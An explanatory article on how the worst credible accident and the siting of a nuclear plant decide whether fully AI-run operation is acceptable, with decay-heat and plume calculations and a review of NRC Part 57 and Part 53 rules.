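# Fully autonomous AI operation of nuclear plants: how the worst accident and the site decide whether it is acceptable

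## What operators do in a nuclear plant, and what it means to remove them

In today's nuclear power plants, licensed operators start the reactor, adjust its power and deal with whatever goes wrong. A fully autonomous plant would run through normal conditions and accidents without any human making decisions, on site or remotely. No commercial power reactor works this way yet, but the techniques are being developed. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely, automatically and in real time.

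Whether a regulator should allow full autonomy depends on the plant and its site, because risk includes how much harm a failure causes as well as how often it happens. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 years of running. If the worst possible mistake would ruin the fuel and close the site for a year, the owner loses money. If it would force a whole city to evacuate, the same AI may be unacceptable. An assessor therefore looks at the plant and its surroundings before looking at the AI. This reasoning works only if the limit on harm holds whatever the AI does. If the AI can switch off the cooling that keeps an accident small, the limit offers much less protection.

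Three example plants span the range. One is a large reactor near a city, producing 3,000 MW of thermal power (heat). About a third of the heat becomes electricity, so the grid receives roughly 1,000 MW.

The next is a microreactor of 10 MW (thermal), or about 3 MW of electricity, on an industrial or remote site. Microreactors typically produce up to a few tens of megawatts, and manufacturers often plan to build them in a factory and move them to their sites. In its proposed rule *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, lists remote communities, military bases and disaster relief among the likely uses. Small test reactors already exist. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, counted four advanced designs that had achieved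 a self-sustaining chain reaction under a US government programme by early July.

The last example is a small reactor on the Moon, producing a few hundred kilowatts of heat to power a base. Dougherty (2026), in *Nuclear microreactors move towards operational capability for military, space energy solutions*, reported that the US firm Antares Nuclear is developing microreactors for space and also plans to place them at two military bases in 2028.

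### Heat, control and cooling

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, the nucleus releases heat and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. Power holds steady when, on average, exactly one neutron from each split causes another. It rises if the average is higher and falls if it is lower. Engineers call the departure from this balance reactivity, and they adjust it mainly with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

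Fewer than one neutron in a hundred comes out late, seconds or even a minute after the atom splits. These late neutrons make control possible, because they slow the reactor's response to a pace that motors and people can follow. If something adds so much reactivity that the chain reaction can sustain itself without them, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Neither an operator nor an AI can react in time then, and only the reactor's own physics can stop the rise. In most designs it helps, because the chain reaction weakens as the temperature goes up, as the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, explains.

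A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing energy. This decay heat starts at six or seven percent of full power and falls to about half a percent after a day. The 3,000 MW plant produces about 200 MW of it at the moment of shutdown and about 15 MW a day later, which is more than the 10 MW microreactor produces at full power. A day after its shutdown, the microreactor gives off around 50 kW, about as much as two household gas boilers.

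The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 was a failure to remove decay heat. A tsunami disabled the reactors' cooling about an hour after they had shut down, and three cores largely melted over the next two or three days. So someone or something must control a reactor's reactivity, cool its fuel and contain its radioactive material at all times. The World Nuclear Association and the NRC give the same list.

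### Release and dose

In a typical large plant the radioactive fragments sit behind several barriers. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of them. Sealed metal tubes surround the pellets, a steel vessel with walls up to 30 cm thick surrounds the tubes, and a concrete containment building at least a metre thick surrounds the vessel. In a radioactive release, some of the material gets past all of these barriers and into air or water that people use. Releases usually start with overheating, which damages the tubes and drives out whatever boils easily. Iodine, which boils at 184°C, and caesium, at 671°C, were the main substances that escaped at Fukushima. People breathe the material in or swallow it with food, and what settles on the ground irradiates them from outside. Radioactive iodine largely disappears within a few months. The most troublesome form of caesium takes thirty years to lose half its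 radioactivity, which is why some evacuations last so long.

Dose measures the radiation a person receives. Its unit, the sievert (Sv), accounts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are to the body. Most everyday doses are given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. US rules often use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv and a CT scan of the abdomen about 10 mSv, while natural sources give an average person 2 or 3 mSv a year. Below roughly 100 mSv, researchers struggle to detect any extra cancers, although regulators assume some risk remains. A dose of 1 Sv received within a few hours causes radiation sickness, and one of 4 or 5 Sv kills about half of the people who get no treatment.

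### The controller, the protection system and the people

A nuclear plant has a controller and a separate protection system. The controller, which can be human or machine, adjusts the plant in normal running. The protection system shuts the plant down when a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. A household water heater has a similar arrangement, with a thermostat that turns the burner up and down and a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure even if the thermostat has jammed. In present plants, operators and automatic loops share the controller's job. An AI could take over all of that job and leave the protection system unchanged.

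That separation improves safety a lot, but it has gaps. The protection system responds only to the quantities it measures, at limits engineers set in advance. It is very good at stopping a chain reaction, but cooling the reactor over the following days may require decisions that those limits don't cover, for example if a valve sticks or a basement floods.

Operators now make those decisions and also do a great deal of routine work. *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators*, an entry in the US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, outlines their job. In normal running, they position the control rods, watch gauges, record test results, and follow written procedures to start up and shut down the reactor. They also isolate equipment so that others can repair it safely, help load and unload fuel, and make inspections outside the control room. When a fault appears, they must notice it, find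 the cause, and correct it or recommend a correction. In an emergency, senior operators direct the others through emergency procedures. The NRC licenses everyone who works the controls or supervises that work. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports about 3,600 active licences at US power reactors, or a little under forty per reactor.

Operators' tasks in an accident that nobody planned for are harder to list. Plants have guidelines for severe accidents, but nobody can know in advance which equipment will still work. At Fukushima, according to the World Nuclear Association, more than two hundred people stayed on site, at first without power and with the cooling systems disabled. Some of what they did required physical work as well as judgement. A software controller, however good its judgement, can only use the motors and valves that still respond to it.

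### Four levels of human oversight

Removing the operators can mean several things, depending on where people remain and what they can still decide. Only one of these arrangements keeps people inside the site boundary, the line beyond which members of the public may be present.

| Level | Where the people are | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | In a control room on site | Everything from small power changes to emergency measures |
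| Remotely operated | In a control room beyond the site boundary | Much the same, over a data link, except for work that needs hands |
| Remotely monitored | Beyond the site boundary, watching plant data | Nothing about running the reactor, though they can send a repair crew or alert the emergency services |
| Unattended | Elsewhere, apart from visits for maintenance or refuelling | Nothing between visits |

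The NRC draws the same line between the two remote levels, defining remote operation as command and control from outside the boundary and remote monitoring as observation. Real proposals can blur this line. For example, a designer might give the people monitoring the plant a single control, a button to shut the reactor down. That reintroduces a human decision, and an assessor would want to know whether safety ever depends on someone pressing the button. Fully autonomous operation covers the unattended level, and also the remotely monitored level as long as the people monitoring only observe.

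The levels describe human involvement and don't specify the type of controller. An AI could run an attended plant while a full crew watches, and simple automatic control loops without AI could run an unattended one.

### Two things called autonomy

On April 3, 1986, engineers in Idaho ran two severe tests on the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor of about 60 MW (thermal). They began each test at full power and blocked the automatic shutdown. In one test they stopped the main coolant pumps, and in the other they cut off the path that carries heat out of the reactor. *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests* reports that natural processes, chiefly thermal expansion, shut the reactor down both times, with no operator action and no damage. As the core grew hotter, its parts expanded, more neutrons leaked out, and the chain reaction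 faded. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which operated the reactor, the temperature settled near its normal level within ten minutes.

This kind of autonomy comes from physics. It is a strong case of passive safety, in which physical effects such as expansion and convection shut down and cool the reactor without power, commands or people. With AI autonomy, the plant stays safe because software keeps making the right decisions. Even the NRC uses "autonomous" for both. Its *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document, described autonomous plants in terms that a capable AI could satisfy, whereas the definition in its proposed rule excludes any reliance on "active control system input".

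The 1986 tests do not show that an AI could safely control even a reactor as forgiving as EBR-II, because nobody touched the controls during the tests, while an AI would be moving them all day. It could pull the rods out too far. It could also raise the power by overcooling the core, because the feedback that weakens the chain reaction in a hot core strengthens it in a cold one. The two tests covered only lost cooling. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* describes work still under way on a control strategy that would let the reactor survive accidents of excess power, the kind that a bad controller is most likely to cause.

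To close the gap, engineers would have to show that the plant stays safe under any sequence of commands the controller is physically able to send. They can make this easier by fitting slow rod motors and mechanical stops, and by keeping the protection system out of the controller's reach. If they succeed, public safety no longer depends on how capable the AI is. The plant is then autonomous by physics, and the AI manages its efficiency. If even one dangerous sequence remains, someone has to show that the AI will not send it, and the tests at EBR-II provide no evidence about the AI's decisions.

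### Why anyone wants to remove the operators

Much of the pressure to remove operators is financial, and it falls almost entirely on small plants. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for training and leave. O*NET OnLine gives the median US reactor operator's pay as $122,610 in 2024, so a single post costs about $613,000 a year in wages alone. The 3,000 MW plant, running 95% of the time, produces more than eight million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the post adds about 7 cents to the cost of each. The 10 MW microreactor produces about 25,000 megawatt-hours a year, so the same post adds around $25 to each. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) projected that electricity from mass-produced microreactors might cost about $120 per megawatt-hour in total. Two posts would add nearly $50, or some 40% of that figure.

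Nearly all of those paid hours are uneventful, though. An owner can get most of the saving by automating the routine work and leaving final authority in an accident to a remote person shared among many reactors. Cost is therefore a good reason to move beyond the attended level, but a rather poor reason to choose unattended operation over remote supervision.

*Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that stationing highly trained staff at distant mines, settlements or oil and gas sites costs too much for reactors there to be economical. It proposes remote operation instead, with operators working elsewhere but still making the decisions.

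Remote operation, however, needs a working communication link. On Earth, storms, equipment faults and cyberattacks can all break it. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which is tolerable for slow adjustments, and losing a relay satellite would be a bigger worry than the delay. A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes. During an outage or a long delay, the plant has to keep itself safe, whether through passive physical processes or AI, because remote operators can't intervene in time. Of all the motives, this need bears most directly on full autonomy.

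The World Nuclear Association quotes a 2009 US Department of Energy handbook that attributes about 80% of events, across several high-risk industries, to human error. The handbook traces only about 30% of those errors, or roughly a quarter of all events, to the individual worker touching the equipment. It traces most of the rest to weaknesses in the organisation, where mistakes people made earlier had no effect until something triggered them. An AI that never made an error could therefore prevent at most the quarter of events that come from operators. The organisation that designs, trains and updates the AI would also be a new source of these delayed mistakes.

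## Step 1: Work out the worst accident the plant could have

An assessor first works out the largest dose that anyone outside the plant could receive. To do this, the assessor chooses a bounding accident, one at least as bad as any other that needs considering, and calculates what radioactive material would escape. The release depends on how much radioactive material the fuel contains, how much energy is available to drive it out, and what barriers are in place to contain it.

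### How much material the fuel holds

Almost all of the hazard comes from the fragments of split atoms, and their quantity is proportional to the heat the reactor has produced. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day splits about one gram of uranium. In a year at full power, the 3,000 MW plant makes a little over a tonne of fragments and the 10 MW microreactor makes about 4 kg.

The fuel itself weighs far more. The NRC found that large water-cooled reactors start an operating cycle with about 71 to 154 tonnes of uranium and other heavy metals. The 71-tonne core still holds about 69 tonnes of them at the end. Most of the other two tonnes has turned into fragments of split atoms, so the core's weight barely changes while its radioactivity grows greatly. Weight is therefore a crude measure of hazard, though it is easy to check.

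### How much energy can drive it out

Once the chain reaction stops, decay heat is the main source of energy. In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found a simple way to estimate it. Each kind of fragment decays at its own rate, but the heat from a large batch of mixed fragments, all created at the same moment, falls roughly as time to the power −1.2. A reactor that has run for a time T contains batches of every age. At a time t after shutdown, the youngest batch has age t and the oldest has age t + T. Adding up the heat from all of them gives:

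P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, and both times are in seconds.

For a reactor that ran for one year (31.5 million seconds) and stopped one day ago (86,400 seconds), the first term in the brackets is 0.103 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.0622 gives 0.0044, or 0.44% of full power, slightly below the rounded 0.5% used earlier. That is about 13 MW in the 3,000 MW plant and 44 kW in the 10 MW plant.

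| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,000 MW plant | 10 MW plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 100 kW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 44 kW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 24 kW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 13 kW |

A licence applicant would use a computer code that tracks each isotope separately, but the formula is accurate enough to show why the two plants behave so differently.

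Suppose the large reactor's steel vessel has 200 square metres of outer surface and the microreactor's has 30. To lose 13 MW by radiation alone, the large vessel's wall would have to exceed 800°C, which would badly weaken the steel, and the fuel inside would be hotter still. The large plant therefore needs a working cooling system. Boiling off water can remove the heat, but a person or machine has to keep supplying about five litres a second. The microreactor's wall could radiate its 44 kW at about 170°C, so the microreactor may not need a pump, provided heat can travel from the fuel to the wall and the surroundings can absorb it.

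The microreactor may also heat up much more slowly. If its core contains 20 tonnes of graphite, the graphite could absorb all the decay heat from the first day and warm by only about 150°C, even if no heat escaped. The large plant's fuel and metal tubes can store about as much heat per degree, but the fuel produces 300 times as much decay heat. If they had no coolant an hour after shutdown, they would warm by nearly 1°C every second.

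A 300 kW reactor on the Moon would still produce 1.3 kW of heat a day after shutdown, about the output of a small electric heater. With no air around it, the reactor would have to radiate that heat into space or pass it into the ground.

Other sources of energy can make an accident worse. Water under high pressure flashes into steam if a pipe breaks. Zirconium, the usual metal for fuel tubes, reacts with steam when it overheats, giving off more heat and also hydrogen, which exploded at Fukushima. A surge in the chain reaction can heat fuel faster than any coolant can remove the heat. Many small designs reduce these dangers by running at low pressure, absorbing a lot of heat, and having strong negative feedback, which means the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up.

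### From the fuel to the site boundary

The assessor next estimates the source term, which is the amount, mix, form and timing of the radioactive material released from the fuel. Form matters because gases such as krypton pass through most filters, while caesium tends to travel as fine particles that settle on surfaces. Timing matters because some substances decay within hours, and a slow release gives people time to leave.

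Iodine-131 shows how much radioactive material the barriers must hold back. The 10 MW microreactor contains about ten thousand trillion becquerels of it (one becquerel is one decay per second). On a still night, a person a few hundred metres downwind might breathe in three ten-millionths of whatever escapes. Each becquerel inhaled adds about nine billionths of a sievert. If all the iodine escaped, that person would receive around 27 Sv, several times a fatal dose.

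To keep the dose below 10 mSv, the fuel and other barriers must let out no more than about one part in 3,000 of the iodine. At the same distance, the barriers in the 3,000 MW plant could let out only about one part in 800,000. Small size greatly reduces the danger, but a small reactor with poor barriers can still endanger people nearby.

Some microreactor designs rely on TRISO fuel, tiny uranium grains coated with layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The coating holds in radioactive material, like a miniature containment building around each grain. It suits a plant run by an AI because it has no valve that a command could open. An ordinary containment building has pipes and ventilation ducts that must be closed in an accident, so the assessor can count on the building only if something other than the AI closes them.

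### Two ways to choose the bounding accident

The NRC's proposed Part 57 rule of May 2026, for microreactors and similar plants, would let applicants choose between two methods. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), an NRC staff briefing, describes both.

For the maximum hypothetical accident, the applicant assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely, and doesn't have to describe a realistic chain of events leading to it. This keeps the analysis fairly simple but makes the result pessimistic.

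For a maximum credible accident, the applicant identifies the worst release that believable events could cause, given the plant's technology, its safety systems and how it runs. This takes more analysis and usually more test data, but it can justify a smaller source term.

Both methods keep the pessimistic assumptions that the barriers leak at the highest rate allowed, one piece of safety equipment fails, and the weather disperses the material poorly. They also assume that someone stands where the total dose is highest and takes no shelter.

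The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries. Suppose one owner uses the hypothetical method and assumes that 1% of the iodine leaves the fuel, while the other pays for tests showing that no credible accident would release more than 0.1%. Near a ground-level release, dose is roughly inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. If the first owner needs a boundary at 400 metres, the second can therefore meet the same dose limit at under 90 metres. The reactors are equally dangerous, but their boundaries differ because the second owner has better evidence about how much iodine the fuel retains.

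The choice of method matters more with an AI controller. The hypothetical accident starts with the release, so it doesn't matter whether a broken pipe or a bad command caused it. For the credible accident, an analyst has to decide which events are credible, and might leave out a harmful series of commands because a competent controller would never send it. The small site boundary would then depend on the AI behaving well, even though the calculation doesn't include the AI. To avoid this, the assessor should treat every command the equipment can carry out as credible.

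### The entry tests and the six design attributes

A reactor would have to pass two tests to qualify for Part 57. Under the dose test, the bounding accident must not expose anyone beyond the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 mSv). Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* compares this with the 25 rem limit for traditional reactors.

The dose test covers the whole accident, whereas a related NRC rule, Part 53, counts only the first 96 hours. Counting the whole accident makes sense for a plant with nobody on site, because the 3,000 MW plant would still be producing nearly 9 MW of decay heat four days after shutdown. The NRC stresses that 1 rem is a yardstick for judging designs, not an acceptable dose for the public.

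The fuel test limits the uranium, plutonium and thorium in each reactor to 10 tonnes. In the NRC's comparison, the advanced and small designs held no more than 9.3 tonnes, except for one large molten-salt reactor that held about 43. The limit therefore falls in a wide gap between the smaller cores and those of large water reactors. The 10 MW microreactor should pass easily, and the 3,000 MW plant would hold at least seven times the limit.

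The fuel test is needed partly because, as the NRC points out, even a large water reactor could meet a dose limit if its site boundary were far enough away. Each person beyond the boundary would receive a low dose, but the core would still contain a huge amount of radioactive material.

Part 57 also lists six design attributes:

- **Reactivity control:** The reactor can control its power, shut down quickly and stay shut down. Its chain reaction weakens as power rises.
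- **Heat removal:** Highly reliable passive cooling removes decay heat during an accident.
- **Fission product retention:** The barriers around the radioactive fragments stay within the temperatures and pressures they can withstand.
- **Shielding:** Solid material protects workers and the public from direct radiation, including during transport.
- **Radioactive effluents control:** The plant monitors and limits its routine releases.
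- **Security by design:** Physical features deal with security threats where possible, so that the plant relies less on guards and procedures.

The first three matter most for the size of an accident. They leave a gap when an AI runs the plant, because the proposed wording requires negative feedback but does not directly limit how much reactivity the controller can add.

### Assume that the controller does its worst

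The limit on harm has to hold whatever the AI does, so the assessor should assume that the AI will act as badly as the hardware allows.

Ordinary accident analysis is often less strict because it treats equipment failures as independent. If two valves each stick once in 1,000 attempts, and nothing links them, both will stick about once in a million attempts. But a controller that commands both valves can put them both in the wrong position with a single mistake. It may also repeat that mistake, or make it just after shutdown, when decay heat is highest. The usual assumption that one piece of safety equipment fails doesn't cover these cases.

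The assessor lists every motor, pump, valve and switch the controller can reach, and notes how far and how fast each can move. The assessor then looks for the combination, order and timing that would do the most harm, counting only equipment the controller can't reach as protection. The same limits have to hold whether the cause is poor training, a bad update or an intruder, so the assessor doesn't need to predict which it would be.

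Three features can keep the harm finite. Hardware can cap the total reactivity the controller is able to add. It can also cap how fast the controller adds it, so that the core has time to heat up and respond. Negative feedback then stops the rise. For a slow change, the result is easy to estimate:

temperature rise = reactivity added ÷ reactivity lost per degree of heating

Suppose a core loses 0.002% of reactivity for each degree it warms, and a mechanical stop prevents the rods from adding more than 0.2%. If the rods added the full 0.2%, the core would settle about 100°C hotter. If the fuel can tolerate that and the core can get rid of the heat, this particular mistake does no serious damage. If the rods could add 1%, the rise would be about 500°C.

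The larger addition, 1%, would also cause a rapid surge in power if it happened suddenly, because the late neutrons that make control possible provide a margin of only about 0.65% in ordinary uranium fuel. The simple formula gives the temperature at which the core might settle, but not how far the temperature would overshoot first, so an engineer would have to calculate the surge separately.

A tight cap makes it harder to run a core for years without refuelling. Fuel loses reactivity as it burns, so such a core needs a lot of spare reactivity at the start. Owners of unattended plants will want this kind of core because refuelling brings people back to the site. Designers can reduce the conflict by mixing in absorbers that burn away along with the fuel. The rods then have less reactivity to hold back, so a controller that withdraws them too far does less harm.

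This step makes that assumption because it aims to find only the size of the worst accident. The assessor considers the accident's likelihood, and how reliable the AI is, later. The assumption may still seem unfair, since safety analyses for existing plants often give human operators credit for following emergency procedures. But the NRC already asks a similar question about people. Under Part 57, an owner could set its own fitness-for-duty rules, which cover matters such as drug testing, if no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above 1 rem. For an AI, it would be safer to drop the word "credible", because engineers know much less about which errors an AI might make.

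Under this assumption, the bounding accident at the 3,000 MW plant includes a melted core if the controller can switch off both the normal and the emergency cooling. If it can also open the containment, the release could be very large. Unless the owner puts those systems out of the AI's control, the case for autonomy has to rest on how rarely the AI would fail, which is hard to show because nobody can test an AI in every situation it might meet. The 10 MW microreactor has a better chance of passing, since an engineer can measure the speed of a rod motor or test a mechanical stop.

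### The accidents nobody imagined

These calculations can't cover an accident that the designers haven't thought of. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi allowed for tsunamis, but much smaller ones than the one that hit in 2011. Assuming that the controller gives the most harmful commands possible helps to find dangerous commands, because the assessor searches everything the hardware can do instead of a list of expected mistakes. This assumption doesn't help with an unexpected earthquake, a manufacturing defect or a chemical reaction that the designers missed.

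Using a maximum hypothetical accident avoids part of the problem, because the applicant doesn't need to know what would start it. But someone still has to estimate how much radioactive material leaves the fuel. If that estimate comes from tests in which the fuel only overheated, it may be too low for an accident that also cracks or corrodes the coating.

The NRC intends the 10-tonne fuel limit as a second barrier against very unlikely events that go beyond the analysed releases, because less fuel means less material to escape and, in the NRC's view, less decay heat. The limit also suits an AI-run plant because no command can add uranium to a sealed core, so it holds even if the AI controller fails badly.

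The limit is fairly weak protection against the unknown, though, because the decay-heat formula depends on the reactor's power and running time, not on the weight of its fuel. A designer can get more power from the same 10 tonnes by using the fuel up faster. In *Part 57*, a commentary sharply critical of the NRC, Devanney expects that a determined designer could get more than 500 MW of electricity from 10 tonnes, which would take about 1,500 MW of heat. By the same formula, one day after shutdown such a reactor would still produce nearly 7 MW of heat, about half as much as the 3,000 MW plant and 150 times as much as the microreactor.

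Devanney would measure the hazard by the largest quantity of radioactive fragments the core could hold. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, a more favourable review, also treats fuel mass as an imperfect stand-in for decay heat and potential release. The NRC asked for comments on replacing the fuel-mass limit with a threshold for how fast the core would heat up if no heat could escape. That threshold would measure the danger from decay heat much more directly, but it would not limit the amount of radioactive material, so a limit on fragments would still be useful.

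An assessor can also test how much an error in the source term would matter. Suppose the bounding accident at the microreactor gives a dose of 10 mSv at the site boundary. The dose would rise to about 100 mSv if ten times as much material escaped, and to about 1 Sv, which can cause radiation sickness, if a hundred times as much did. The claim that the fuel retains almost all of its radioactive material therefore needs strong evidence, preferably from tests that heat and damage real fuel until it fails.

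## Step 2: Place the plant on a site

The same release can harm nobody or thousands of people, depending on where it happens. Once the assessor has a source term, they trace the material downwind and count the people in its path.

### How a release reaches people

Wind carries the material away from the plant while turbulence spreads it out, so the air contains less of it further downwind. Engineers usually start with the Gaussian plume model, which assumes that the concentration follows a bell curve across the plume. For a release near the ground, the concentration directly downwind is:

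χ = Q ÷ (π × σy × σz × u)

Here χ is the concentration at ground level in becquerels per cubic metre, Q is the release rate in becquerels per second, and u is the wind speed in metres per second. The plume's spread is σy sideways and σz vertically, both in metres. Both grow with distance, and engineers have standard formulas for them in different weather. If Q is the total release instead of the rate, χ becomes the concentration added up over the time the plume takes to pass. Multiplying that by a person's breathing rate gives the amount inhaled.

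Suppose a plant releases 100 trillion becquerels of iodine-131 on a calm night, with a wind of 1.5 metres per second. That is 1% of what the 10 MW microreactor holds, or about one part in 30,000 of what the 3,000 MW plant holds. At 400 metres the plume has spread about 23.5 metres sideways and 10.7 metres upwards, and the formula gives a time-integrated concentration of 84 billion becquerel-seconds per cubic metre. A person breathing 0.00035 cubic metres a second inhales about 30 million becquerels and receives a dose of roughly 270 mSv. At 4 km the spreads are 203 and 55 metres, and the dose is 6 mSv.

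The number of people affected depends on the population density around the plant. The table compares a rural area that has 10 people per square kilometre with a city that has 3,000. The total dose is the sum of the doses to everyone under the plume within 20 km of the plant.

| Where homes begin | Highest dose | People above 10 mSv, countryside | People above 10 mSv, city | Total dose, countryside | Total dose, city |
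|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 270 mSv | 4 | 1,300 | 0.5 Sv | 160 Sv |
| 4 km | 6 mSv | 0 | 0 | 0.4 Sv | 110 Sv |

Moving the nearest homes from 400 metres to 4 km removes every dose above 10 mSv, because the strip of ground with doses that high is only 2.8 km long. But the total dose falls by only about a third. The plume widens as it thins, so further out more people each receive less. Regulators assume that extra cancers are proportional to the total dose, and on that assumption an empty zone around the plant does a lot for the worst-placed person and much less for the population as a whole. Choosing the countryside over the city cuts the total 300-fold. (The sum ignores iodine that settles on the ground along the way. Including it would make the far doses smaller and the benefit of moving the homes somewhat larger.)

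Weather can matter as much as distance. On a sunny afternoon with a breeze of 3 metres per second, rising air mixes the plume upwards and the dose at 4 km would be about fifty times lower. Rain increases contamination of the ground beneath it by washing material out of the air, and leaves heavily contaminated patches far from the plant.

All these doses assume that nobody leaves or goes indoors. At 1.5 metres per second the plume reaches 400 metres in under five minutes, 4 km in about 45 minutes and 16 km in three hours. People at 400 metres can't escape once the release has started, so they depend on a warning while the fuel is still heating up. A core that takes days to overheat leaves time to warn them and for them to leave, provided someone or something recognises the problem and raises the alarm.

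Food and land extend the harm well beyond the plume's passage. Iodine settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Authorities can block this route by banning the milk for a few months, if they act quickly. Caesium is harder to deal with because it stays in the soil for decades. A simple division gives an upper limit on the land affected:

largest possible area = caesium released ÷ contamination level of concern

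After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities put land under strict control if it had more than 555,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre. Dividing the caesium-137 a reactor releases by this threshold gives the largest area it could contaminate to that level. The microreactor would hold about 2,000 trillion becquerels after five years at full power, and if 1% escaped, it could contaminate at most about 40 square kilometres. The large plant might hold 300,000 trillion, and 1% of that could contaminate up to about 5,000 square kilometres. The actual area would be smaller because fallout is uneven, and much of it lands in places that stay below the threshold or go far above it. For Chernobyl, the same calculation gives 150,000 square kilometres, but only about 10,000 exceeded the threshold.

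### US rules on distance

US siting rules use this kind of calculation to set three distances from the reactor. The applicant assumes a major release from the core and accounts for the containment's leak rate and the local weather.

- **Exclusion area:** The owner controls all access to this area. As an early explanation kept by the NRC puts it, nobody would normally live there. Under the older version of the rule, in eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, a person at its edge must not receive more than 25 rem (250 mSv) in the first two hours.
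- **Low population zone:** The residents around the exclusion area must be few enough for the authorities to evacuate or shelter them. A person who stays at the zone's outer edge while the whole cloud passes must not receive more than 25 rem. The rule sets no maximum density, because the number of people who can get out depends on the roads and on how well the authorities have planned.
- **Population centre distance:** The nearest edge of any town with more than about 25,000 residents must be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of the low population zone. If that zone ends at 4.5 km, the town can't begin closer than 6 km.

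The newer Part 53 rule keeps all three distances and the 25 rem limit. Its section *Population-related considerations* applies the limit at the exclusion area's edge to any two-hour period after the release begins, so an applicant has to find the two hours with the highest dose.

A dose of 25 rem is a quarter of the dose that causes radiation sickness. The NRC uses it as a reference value for comparing sites when considering very unlikely accidents, and doesn't regard it as acceptable for the public, even in an emergency. For the release in the example above, 25 rem would put the edge of the exclusion area a little beyond 400 metres, while the 1 rem limit in Part 57's entry test would put it at 2.8 km.

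Regulators originally relied on distance partly because they had little evidence about other protections. In an early notice of the siting rule, which the NRC still publishes, they expected operating experience to show how well engineered safeguards protect the public compared with isolation. Large reactors have since provided decades of that experience, but AI controllers have provided hardly any, so the old argument for isolation applies again wherever public safety would depend on the AI.

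The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would divide power reactors into two tiers by their "unmitigated consequence". This is the dose at the edge of the exclusion area if safety equipment did nothing to reduce the release. Reactors below 25 rem would be in Tier 1 and could use simpler site studies. All others would be in Tier 2, including any reactor whose owner hasn't worked out the dose.

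The NRC chose this measure because an earthquake or similar event can disable every safety control at once. A bad AI controller could also disable every system it can reach, so the same calculation is useful for judging autonomy. If the dose stays below 25 rem without the reactor's safety equipment, an AI can't make the accident much worse by switching that equipment off. The assessor would still have to include other ways the AI might make the accident worse, such as adding reactivity.

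The proposal would also let an applicant build closer to a large town, or inside one, by showing that the benefits to society justify the extra risk. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) notes that the general preference for less populated areas would remain. The NRC's examples of benefits include reusing the site of a retired fossil-fuel plant, shorter power lines and easier access to skilled workers. These are real advantages, but none of them lowers anyone's radiation dose, and the people who gain from a shorter power line may not live next to the reactor. The NRC has yet to write the guidance on weighing benefits against risk, so nobody can say how strict the test would be.

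### Emergency planning zones

Besides the siting rules, which govern where people may live, there are emergency planning zones, which define who must be ready to act. For a large US reactor, the inner zone has a radius of about 10 miles (16 km). Inside it, the authorities order protective measures as soon as the plant declares a general emergency, the highest alert level, without waiting to measure a release. The outer zone has a radius of about 50 miles (80 km) and is for protecting food and water.

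The inner zone covers about 800 square kilometres. It would contain 8,000 people at the countryside density used above and 2.4 million at the city density. A wind of 1.5 metres per second crosses the zone in three hours, and no authority could evacuate 2.4 million people in that time.

The NRC has long set the zones case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for those below 250 MW (thermal). Since 2023 it has also let owners scale the zone to the dose if their reactor is water-cooled and below 1,000 MW (thermal) or uses another coolant. The inner zone then covers only the area where people might receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and would need prompt protection. The release in the example would give a zone with a radius of 2.8 km and an area of about 25 square kilometres. If the dose stays below 1 rem everywhere outside the site boundary, the zone ends there and the NRC requires no dedicated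 radiation emergency plan for the surrounding area. The July proposal would open this method to large water-cooled reactors.

Scaling the zone makes sense, since a 10 MW reactor doesn't need as large a zone as one 300 times as powerful. But scaling makes the emergency plan depend on the same source term as the site boundary. If the fuel releases a hundred times more than the owner calculated, people live too close and have no emergency plan. A fixed 16 km zone is crude, but it still works when the calculation is wrong.

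### What Part 57 would change

NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would go further for microreactors, replacing the Part 100 siting rules with graded site studies, which are less detailed for plants that can do less harm. Owners could use existing earthquake, flood and weather data that met the NRC's quality standards. A single construction permit could cover many sites or a large area, including places within population centres. Part 57 would also define no emergency planning zone. A qualifying plant has to keep the dose at the site boundary below 1 rem for the whole accident, so a zone scaled to the dose would normally end at the boundary anyway.

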